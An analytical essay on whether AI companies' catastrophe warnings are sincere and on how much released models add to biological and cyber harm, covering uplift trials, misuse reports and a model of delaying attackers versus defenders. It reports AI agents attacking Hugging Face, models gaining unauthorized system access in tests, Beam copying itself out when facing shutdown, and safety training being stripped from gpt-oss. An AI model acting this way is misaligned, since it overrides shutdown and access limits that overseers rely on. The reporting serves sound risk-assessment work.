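If danger sold shares, a company would emphasize it in its prospectus, the document that describes a business to investors before an *initial public offering* (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic did warn in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Its list of risks was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

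But companies have to disclose their risks before they sell shares, so Anthropic's lawyers would probably have included such warnings whatever its executives believed. The tone is more informative, because a company that thought fear attracted investors would have emphasized the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentioned the danger of extinction only briefly and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

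Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that the investor Gavin Baker criticized Amodei in August for turning the public against AI with his warnings. Baker worried that this made business harder for AI companies, and it had fed opposition to new data centers. Amodei replied that the public distrusted AI mainly because companies had not yet delivered on their big promises. Whoever is right about the cause, Baker wants AI companies to prosper and wishes Amodei would sound more cheerful, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that gloom is good marketing.

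*The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026) retains part of the theory. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, thinks the people issuing warnings believe them, but that each round still produces publicity. Outsiders can therefore discount claims about a model's power, even sincere ones, more heavily than admissions that a company can't control it.

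### What a slowdown would do to the share price

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each in the biggest IPO on record. The shares closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The seven founders plan to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The 20% they would keep was worth $28 billion, an average of $4 billion per founder, so they still have a lot of money at stake.

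A call to slow down could serve that interest if competitors had to slow down too, but a leading company that slowed down alone could lose badly. To take invented figures, suppose a company has a 50% chance of becoming the market leader, and only the leader makes money. A slowdown delays the profits by a year, and investors value a dollar next year at about 91 cents today. If every competitor slows down too, and this raises the company's chance of leading to 60%, its value rises by about 9% (0.91 × 60/50 ≈ 1.09). If it slows down alone and its chance falls to 30%, it loses about 45% of its value (0.91 × 30/50 ≈ 0.55).

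Anthropic's position fits this pattern. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company will let in outside evaluators whatever its competitors do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does too. A sincere company might take the same position, because stopping alone could give the lead to a competitor it trusts less.

Even a shared slowdown could hurt Anthropic. Mills reports that Anthropic has $750 billion in computing commitments, some of which require minimum payments even if demand falls. If slower progress meant slower growth in sales, Anthropic could end up paying for machines it didn't need.

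Anthropic's share price can't yet settle the question of Amodei's motives, because he called for a slowdown in September, before the shares began trading. He kept arguing for restraint after the IPO, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), so wanting to complete the sale can't fully explain his position, though he still has a stake in the company. If the shares start to rise whenever limits on all developers become more likely, there will be stronger grounds for suspecting his motives.

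### Rules that shut out competitors

*Regulatory capture* happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy in the Trump administration, accuses Anthropic of it. He says Anthropic uses fear to obtain rules so strict that only a company like itself can easily comply, which would eliminate start-ups and open models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same charge, arguing that Anthropic can afford staff to handle complicated rules but a ten-person start-up can't.

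One way to test this is to look at who would have to follow the rules Anthropic has asked for. Besides its federal proposals, the company has backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to The Decoder.

| What Anthropic supports | Whom it would bind | Who might gain an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| State transparency laws | Large AI developers, including Anthropic | Smaller developers |
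| Federal testing rules, with power to block dangerous releases | Developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Smaller developers, and large ones that keep their weights private |
| Limits on exports of advanced chips | Chipmakers and their Chinese customers | American AI developers, including Anthropic |
| A coordinated slowdown | All the leading developers | Whichever company is ahead when it starts |

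The federal proposal is the strongest evidence against Sacks's theory. The framework that Anthropic published alongside Amodei's June essay applies only above those financial thresholds, and only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the start-up with ten people is exempt. The proposal slows the biggest companies down and gives smaller ones an advantage, which is what Amodei told his critics Anthropic tries to do when it proposes rules.

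The threshold may even exempt too much. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's statement that most of its recent leading models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold, and that many used considerably less. As training methods improve, somebody could build a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

Unlike start-ups, large competitors such as Meta would have to comply. A power to block releases would most affect companies that publish their models' weights, because those releases can't be undone. Anthropic would gain from that, although Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open weights. Limits on chip exports would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors more directly. The *Examiner* article argues that these limits have backfired by pushing Beijing to build up its own chip industry.

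Yet a rule can benefit an established company and still be justified. Kahn points out that restaurant chains probably cope with regulation more easily than family businesses do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with food safety rules. One useful check is whether people with nothing to gain support the same rule. The academic Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, for example, want extra tests for open-weight models. Anthropic would probably benefit from such tests, so their details should be examined, but that benefit is a poor reason to reject them.

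Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, worries less about start-ups than about who writes the rules. He accuses executives of engineering a panic while asking to govern themselves, and he links the panic to the fortunes they would make from IPOs and to businesses he thought were probably unprofitable. He seems to be wrong about Anthropic's profitability, since Mowshowitz found a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026. But the objection to companies writing their own rules doesn't depend on whether they make money.

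In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) applies the same objection to Amodei's promise of employee-like access for outside evaluators. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects that, without that threat, the evaluators would end up like Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. If they sat beside Anthropic's staff and did similar work for a fifth of the pay, he argues, they would eventually apply for jobs there.

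*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, gives him some support. It disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was hardly a captured auditor, since it was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that evidence was missing, but readers can't check its reasoning. Anthropic's federal framework would also have each developer engage its own evaluator, and this complaint about capture holds up better than the others.

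### Distraction and blame

Atal Ahmadzai argues in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026) that talk of AI "going rogue" shifts responsibility from the company to the machine. If people picture the July attack on Hugging Face as the work of a scheming agent, they may not ask about flawed procedures, reckless competition or weak regulation. Newport made a related complaint in a September essay that the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) republished. He writes that nobody would let Ford's chief executive change the subject to flying cars if the company's cars were catching fire.

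If Ahmadzai is right, we would expect companies to describe their accidents as signs of how independently their machines can act, and to say little about their own mistakes. OpenAI did emphasize what its agents had done. But Kahn reports that the company also paused parts of its training for two weeks and tightened the closed environments in which it tests models. Tightening them amounted to admitting that the old ones were inadequate.

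Anthropic's behavior fits the theory even less well. According to Mills, the company disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. It also said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, a statement that a company wanting to blame a rogue machine would have left out.

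Warnings also offer companies little legal protection. Newport himself thinks they may hurt the companies in court, and a company that has publicly predicted a harm will find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote little about the risks to everybody else. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic wants to distract the public. Ahmadzai's point about responsibility is stronger. OpenAI chose the test, the goal and the containment, so it is responsible for the attack regardless of how its agents reasoned. But someone can hold OpenAI responsible and still fear rogue AI.

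### A closed community

Newport's September essay also explains the speakers' fear without treating them as cynics. He traces it to the *rationalists*, a community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's online writing and regarded uncontrolled superintelligence as the gravest threat to humanity. Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind to their first major investor. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly led a weekly reading group on Yudkowsky's texts, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over a concern that rationalists had been among the first to raise. Newport argues that people who have absorbed these ideas take it for granted that AI will transform everything, so their alarm needn't mean they have discovered anything frightening. Karpf agrees and calls them "ideologues".

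If so, people's alarm should depend more on their ties to this community than on their knowledge of AI. Newport gives two examples of calm outside the community. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismisses the fear as science fiction, and people in China treat AI as a less risky technology to share and sell. But Huang sells chips to AI developers, and Chinese companies gain influence abroad by giving models away, so both have other reasons to sound calm.

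Alexander cites a 2024 survey that goes against the theory. Of the 1,580 AI researchers surveyed, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Some of them may have got the idea from rationalists, but a fear that half of the surveyed researchers share is no longer the belief of one closed group.

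The theory also explains forecasts better than observations. Shared reading might lead people to expect a disaster, but it didn't make OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. The theory gives readers a fair reason to discount that estimate, but little reason to discount an incident report.

### Where the explanations conflict

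Evidence for one of these explanations is often evidence against another, so critics of the companies can't simply add them all together. The marketing theory assumes that speakers exaggerate on purpose, while the closed-community theory assumes that they mean what they say. Daniel Kokotajlo risked money when he left OpenAI, which counts against the first theory and fits the second. Stoller uses both, describing a panic that executives engineered and also a "quasi-religious order" of believers.

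In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Karl Bode avoids the contradiction by separating engineers who have frightened themselves from executives who want to sell software and write the rules. If he is right, executives' warnings should change with the needs of the business. Sam Altman's record fits, since he became more reassuring as ChatGPT succeeded and later started warning again. The New Republic compares AI executives to oil companies, which played down global warming until policymakers took it seriously, then published their own plans for dealing with it. Amodei's record fits Bode's account poorly, because he was discussing the danger years before he had a company to promote.

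Karpf combines the explanations more successfully, without assuming a plot. He thinks that Amodei is sincere, that the warnings bring publicity anyway, and that commercial interest shapes which rules Amodei proposes. But Karpf also claims that people like Amodei oppose government intervention, whereas Anthropic's June framework would let the government block a release and fine companies in proportion to their worldwide revenue.

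### Companies that keep building

Newport argues in his June essay that if the companies believe their work could kill everyone, they should stop immediately and use all their resources to make others stop. If they don't believe it, he says, they are frightening millions of people for money. He considers their conduct monstrous in either case. Karpf similarly observes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

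Amodei answers that the danger depends on how carefully people build AI, and that authoritarian powers might build it if his company didn't. Newport's dilemma leaves out this third position. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is 15% if a careful company quits and 12% if it stays. That person could be terrified and keep building without contradiction. But every company can tell itself it is the careful one, and then the race that frightens them all continues. Newport also points to the American biotechnology industry, which in the 1990s lobbied for limits on the worst uses of genetic engineering and did not rush to clone humans before China could.

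A company that sincerely held Amodei's position would still make some sacrifices on its own and be wary of the most dangerous work. The companies' record on this is mixed. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Pentagon labeled the company a national security risk. The refusal was expensive, but it concerned a different danger. In mid-August, OpenAI still had some of its largest training runs on hold while it added safety controls.

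But in February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy to remove a commitment to pause development. Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Amodei had cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors as a reason to slow down. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid such self-improvement "without human oversight", which does not rule out self-improvement under human supervision. Yet the company has told investors that its models may advance faster than its safety measures.

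This conduct shows that the companies have often put competition ahead of their fears, though not that they are lying about them. Even someone who believes their warnings therefore has reason to doubt their promises. Karpf expects them to abandon any promise that becomes inconvenient, so he doesn't want them in charge of the controls. He doesn't trust the current American government to run them either, and would rather slow the industry by opposing its data centers.

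## How much a released model adds to real-world harm

Whatever developers' motives are, the danger of a released model depends on its marginal risk, which researchers have started to measure.

### From a test score to an attack

A model can score well on a virology test without making anyone better able to start an epidemic. An attacker needs knowledge, practical skill, materials and intent to cause harm, and must also evade DNA screening, the police and anyone else who might intervene. A model might help a lot with some of these and hardly at all with others.

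Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who wants to release a pathogen has a 50% chance of working out a sound plan, a 5% chance of then managing the laboratory work, a 20% chance of getting the materials and a 50% chance of escaping notice. The overall chance of success is 0.25%. A model that made a sound plan certain would raise the overall chance to 0.5%. A model that only raised the chance of managing the laboratory work to 20% would raise the overall chance to 1%. A model with complete textbook knowledge might therefore add less danger than one that can correct a beginner's technique.

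Zhang lists automated tests, expert red-teaming and uplift trials as the main ways to assess misuse before release. Records of actual misuse become available only after release.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | The model's knowledge and its skill at computer tasks | Whether a person could use the answers |
| Red-teaming by experts | How much dangerous help a skilled user can get | Whether a beginner could get the same help or use it |
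| Uplift trials on paper or on a computer | How much the model improves people's answers or plans | Laboratory skill, materials, intent and evasion |
| Uplift trials in a laboratory | Whether people can do the physical work | Materials, intent and evasion |
| Records of misuse | What people with real aims attempted | What they would have managed without the model, and misuse nobody noticed |

Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but can't show it is safe. He is right about safety in general, but a trial with people can put a rough upper limit on how much a particular model helps a particular kind of user.

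### Beginners in a laboratory

The largest such trial found that AI gave beginners little or no help in finishing laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked in a real laboratory without instruction.

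Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at keeping human cells alive and growing (69% against 55%), though even that difference could be due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

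The trial's estimated range includes the doubling that Amodei thought possible in mid-2025 but not the tripling he also mentioned, at least for beginners doing this kind of work.

The trial was too small to show much more, because so few people succeeded. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a near-doubling of the success rate.

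Novices did much better on computer-based biology tasks when they had AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI answered more than 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices who had only the internet. On one virology test, the scores were 28% and 5%. The two studies differ in more than their setting, but together they suggest that models were much better at supplying knowledge than skill.

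### What an old result says about new models

Hong and colleagues tested models that are now well over a year old. Their result is good evidence that, in mid-2025, models could help beginners in a laboratory less than their high test scores suggested. Whether this still holds depends on why the beginners failed.

Hong and colleagues found signs of two causes. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't easily spot the errors. Better models should make fewer such mistakes. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hand techniques are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading. A model that writes better text won't fix that, though one that can watch the user through a camera might.

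The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory, and some tasks were easier than the real ones, so even those who succeeded might not have managed on their own. But they had only 39 four-hour sessions and couldn't study at home, whereas a determined attacker could spend a year on the work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

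In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on people who abused Claude, Anthropic writes that its 2025 models were clearly far from being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It says it can't give the same assurance about its current models.

The newest trial tested a recent model, but participants only wrote plans. Before releasing its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026, the American company Reflection AI compared it with Kimi K3. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to plan a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored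 56, about 85% of that group's total.

Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps a novice, but the trial is too weak to show this. It had no group without AI, so the results can't show whether either model helps more than a search engine. Ten people is also a small sample. If one user in five could get serious help from a model, a group of ten would still include no such user about 11% of the time. The person who scored 56 matters more than the average, since one successful attacker is enough to cause an epidemic. Nobody tested that person's plan in a laboratory, though, so it may have been useless in practice.

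### What people have done with a hosted model

Anthropic's September report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of the people involved did a lot of damage, while others mainly tried to.

| Who used Claude | What they attempted | What they achieved, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | Espionage against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
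| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Data theft and extortion | Stole more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
| One French-speaking activist | Break-ins at European political parties, media and think tanks | Took about 140,000 records, some of which revealed people's political opinions |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Break-ins at about 50 organizations | Stole students' data from one company and got into another's live systems, among other intrusions |
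| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success |
| Scientists in five biology cases | Research on viruses and toxins that could also serve a weapons program | Research plans, grant applications and toxin designs; Anthropic doesn't assert that anyone meant harm |

Most of the damage Anthropic could confirm was stolen data. The biology cases show that scientists at state-linked institutions want help from American models and will evade restrictions to get it, but not that anyone used Claude to make a weapon. Anthropic doesn't present the cases as evidence that an attack is near.

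The report also can't show how much Claude added. Anthropic judges uplift by how fast, how widely and how deeply an attacker could operate, but it has no comparison group of criminals without AI. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, so some of these thefts would probably have happened anyway. Their speed is harder to explain without AI, since in one theft AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. The lone activist's campaign is probably the best evidence of uplift, because Anthropic thinks it would have needed several skilled people a year earlier.

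Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so the cases are weak evidence of how common such misuse is. When the company examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Bengio and colleagues found that crimes committed with AI-generated content, such as scams and blackmail, are well documented, but that systematic data on their frequency and severity are limited.

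All of these people used a hosted model, but nobody keeps such records for private copies of open-weight models, so these cases don't show that hosted models are more dangerous. A fuller record might include more cases like the following two. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for attacking air defenses also ran another model on his organization's own network, and the House committees' report mentions an attack on South Korean banks with a tool built on a DeepSeek model. No one knows how much misuse of open-weight models goes unseen.

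The biology cases also give some idea of what hosted safeguards accomplish. One researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher had to use two weak, older models, which Anthropic estimates gave limited, mostly clerical help. If Anthropic had published the weights of its stronger models, the researcher could have used those.

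One developer's safeguards prevent less harm when another developer's model will answer the same question. For example, a company that resold AI model access to virologists automatically sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

Anthropic concludes that only approved users should get the most advanced biological abilities. This suits its business, since it sells hosted access, but two of its cases support the conclusion. The filters let toxin research through by design, because the same work could lead to a painkiller or a poison.

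### Testing the model an attacker would build

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out what attackers could do with its weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers retrained the model, first to stop refusing and then to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing.

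After retraining, gpt-oss refused almost none of the unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. In biology, it beat OpenAI's hosted model o3 by one point on one of the company's own tests and did worse on the others. On tests from outside the company, it roughly matched o3 and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. Its hacking ability improved little, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed a simulated network attack without hints.

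OpenAI used these results to answer two questions in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach the level of danger that OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known threat. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the altered model stayed below that level. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The company found that on most tests another open model already scored about as well.

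This is a much better test than counting how often the original model refuses, but it has gaps. OpenAI didn't retrain the rival open models, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them and overstated how much gpt-oss added. A more serious gap is that attackers may later have better methods and tools. The study also measured only the model's scores, so it can't show how much the model would help a person in a laboratory.

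The study also raises doubts about whether filtering training data can protect an open model. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had no such cut. This doesn't refute the evidence that Bengio and colleagues cite for filtering, because a model can still learn a great deal from the half that remains.

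Safeguards on later releases have varied. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks in tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation that found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the best closed models in ability but far behind them in safety.

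Reflection's comparison of 13 open models shows that their safeguards vary widely. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77% of 398 high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 65% and gpt-oss refused 61%. None of the other ten, which included Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, refused more than 36%. These differences matter for someone who downloads a model and asks it a dangerous question on impulse, but much less for anyone who can make or find an altered copy.

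### Beam and the rising baseline

Reflection rated Beam's risk "Limited" in all four categories it considers most severe: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The rating means that, compared with similar open-weight models, Beam does not materially help attackers more than defenders or materially expand the threats people face. Reflection uses this marginal-risk test to decide whether to release a model.

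Beam's biology results show that a "Limited" rating does not mean a model is safe. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of the 13 models, while the reference score for human experts was 31%. Beam could still count as "Limited" because GLM-5.2 scored 60.7% and even the weakest of the 13 scored 48%. An attacker who already has GLM-5.2 gains almost no knowledge from Beam, but all 13 models could be dangerous. If Kimi K3 could help someone start an epidemic, a new model that was just as helpful would also be "Limited".

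The same problem affects Reflection's most serious rating for cyberattacks, "Critical". A model receives this rating only if it contributes decisively to an attack that would have been impossible with an already released open model or with a leading closed model that lacks strong safeguards. Once one developer publishes a model that dangerous, later models with the same capabilities cannot be rated "Critical".

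The baseline has risen quickly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran several open models through the same test of breaking into software. DeepSeek's original R1, from January 2025, scored 27%. An updated R1 scored 36%, gpt-oss 42%, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, 51%. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, and it did no better than that model on a second hacking test. Even so, the best open score on the first test nearly doubled within a year, through a series of smaller increases. Wallace and colleagues had warned of this in their study of gpt-oss and advised developers to consider a model's total risk as well as the risk it adds.

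Average scores can mislead too, because an attacker with a private copy can keep trying. On a test of whether an AI agent could get hazardous DNA sequences past screening, Beam ranked eleventh of 13 on average but fifth when graders counted only its best of three attempts.

The loss-of-control rating also deserves a closer look. In simulated tests, Beam never interfered with its own shutdown in the scenarios designed to tempt it to do so. But in about 30% of the tests for unauthorized persistence, it attempted or committed a clear violation. All of these violations came from one scenario, in which Beam learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a job and began copying itself to an outside workspace. It usually acknowledged beforehand that this wasn't allowed. Reflection was somewhat reassured that Beam was trying to finish its task rather than preserve itself. That motive is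 less reassuring after the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents were also mainly trying to do well on a task.

### What would change people's minds

A larger laboratory trial with current models would help most. It should compare a leading open-weight model, with its refusals removed, with both the internet alone and an older open model, to measure the new model's marginal effect. The trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from the 6.6% success rate in Hong and colleagues' trial. A longer trial could use fewer people if more of them finished.

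If beginners with the new model did no better than the others, people who fear that open weights will let amateurs make pathogens should worry considerably less about that model. They could still worry about trained biologists, whom the trial wouldn't cover. If a quarter of the beginners with the new model finished, skeptics could no longer rely on the argument that knowing how to do the work is different from being able to do it. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Since it would benefit from a reassuring result, it should publish its plan and its measure of success in advance, as Hong and colleagues did.

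For cyberattacks, we would learn more from better records than from another test. Investigators could report which model an attacker used, whether it was hosted or open, and what the attacker could do before using it. If serious break-ins repeatedly involved unskilled people who turned to altered open models after hosted models refused to help, defenders of open release would have to accept that the weights were adding real harm. If the attackers were mostly experienced criminals using stolen accounts on hosted models, as in several of Anthropic's cases, a ban on open weights would do little to stop them, and its supporters should focus more on securing hosted access.

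## Whether holding a model back delays attackers more than defenders

Withholding a model delays only the people who can't get something comparable elsewhere. If a criminal group can buy or steal a substitute within months, while a hospital's security staff must wait for the developer's approval, withholding the model may delay the hospital more than the criminals.

### Commey's welfare model

Commey built an economic model of this problem. In it, a laboratory already has an AI model that is useful for both attack and defense, and three groups might use it. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organized criminals, have the means to pursue substitutes. Opportunists don't, so they use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many separate people and organizations that maintain and protect software.

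The laboratory chooses among four policies:

1. Controlled access, which keeps the model hosted or gated.
2. A defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model early and the public gets the weights later.
3. Immediate release of the weights with safeguards.
4. Immediate release of the weights with minimal restrictions.

Commey assumes that skilled attackers can strip the safeguards under the third policy. The safeguards still deter some opportunists but also hinder some honest work. He scores each policy by adding up its benefits over time, then subtracting the harm and a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. Harm grows more than proportionally with the attackers' lead over defenders, so a large lead is especially harmful.

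Under controlled access, skilled attackers and defenders each wait a random time for a substitute. Attackers find one at a rate of λ_S per year and defenders at λ_D, and the average wait is one divided by the rate. Commey's starting values are 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. Rates from separate routes add up. If a state could expect to steal suitable weights at a rate of 0.4 a year and to find a suitable foreign release at 0.6, its combined rate would be 1.0 and its average wait would be one year.

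A substitute counts only if it is good enough for the task. A model that finds software flaws well may be a poor substitute for one that can also fix them.

Commey's first result is that restriction gives attackers more time with the capability than defenders if and only if λ_S is greater than λ_D. This doesn't show that release is the better policy, because the result leaves out the opportunists. He calls his results elementary, but they are useful because they separate quantities that people usually conflate when they argue about delay.

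### What release adds for each group

Suppose a model gives a group capability worth q, and the chance that the group would still have no substitute at time t is e^(−λt). Releasing the model now then adds an expected q·e^(−λt) to what the group can do at time t. With Commey's starting rates, and if the model is equally useful to both groups, release adds 0.39q for skilled attackers and 0.50q for defenders after one year, so defenders gain more.

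Opportunists gain the most from release. They have almost no way to get a substitute, so their λ is close to zero and release gives them nearly all of q. Whether release does more good than harm then depends on how much damage each group does with the capability and how much protection defenders get from it.

With other inputs, release helps attackers more than defenders. If defenders can easily get substitutes (λ_D = 1.5) and attackers can't (λ_S = 0.2), release adds 0.82q for attackers and 0.22q for defenders after a year. Attackers can also gain more even if they find substitutes faster than defenders do, provided the model is much more useful for attack than for defense.

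In a simplified version of the model, Commey works out how quickly skilled attackers would have to find substitutes before immediate release beats controlled access. The threshold is λ* = ρθ/(1−θ), where ρ is the discount rate, which he sets at 0.35 a year. The ratio θ is the advantage control would have if attackers could never find a substitute, divided by the most harm control could prevent by keeping the AI model from skilled attackers.

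If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35, so release is better when skilled attackers need less than about 2.9 years on average to find substitutes. If θ is 0.9, release is better only when they need less than about four months. If opportunists would do so much damage, or the permanent losses would be so large, that θ is 1 or more, release is never better, however quickly skilled attackers find substitutes. Someone who says "the Chinese will have it in six months anyway" has therefore given only one of the numbers needed to make the argument.

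### When a head start works

A defender-first window tries to get the benefits of both restriction and release. It gives defenders a head start only if they finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is:

μ/(μ+λ_S) · (1−e^(−(μ+λ_S)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders would beat attackers in a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. Two year-long windows can give very different results.

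| | Quick repairs, slow attackers | Slow repairs, quick attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders' rate, μ | 2.5 (about 5 months on average) | 0.5 (2 years) |
| Attackers' rate, λ_S | 0.95 (about a year) | 4 (3 months) |
| Chance of winning with no time limit | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Chance that somebody finishes within the year | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Chance that the window works | 0.70 | 0.11 |

Lengthening the second window would barely help, because even an endless one succeeds only one time in nine, but faster repairs would help a great deal. The formula describes one typical repair and leaves out repairs that fail and selected defenders who leak the model.

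### How often each policy wins

With Commey's starting values, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, which does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. He warns against reading the length as advice, since it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed. He then varied thirteen of the inputs across 2,048 combinations, and repeated this with narrower and wider ranges.

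| Policy | Share of wins, main ranges | Share of wins, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Commey assumed all of these inputs, so each share is the percentage of his invented cases that a policy won, not the probability that the policy is right. Controlled access won only 7.7% of cases with the narrower ranges, so an analyst could make it look either nearly useless or about as good as any other policy just by changing the input ranges.

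How the shares change with the assumptions is more informative than their size. Controlled access came out ahead in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. The attackers' speed in finding substitutes mattered less, with the share for controlled access falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of the range to 12.9% in the fastest. On these assumptions, the number of amateurs who would misuse a free model matters more than how soon a foreign intelligence agency gets one.

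Nobody has measured either of those quantities. Commey also says nobody has measured how long defenders take to find substitutes and to turn access into working protection, how much extra security work broad participation produces, or how often hosted models refuse legitimate defenders.

### How far open models lag in hacking

The nearest available measurement is the lag between closed and open-weight models. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

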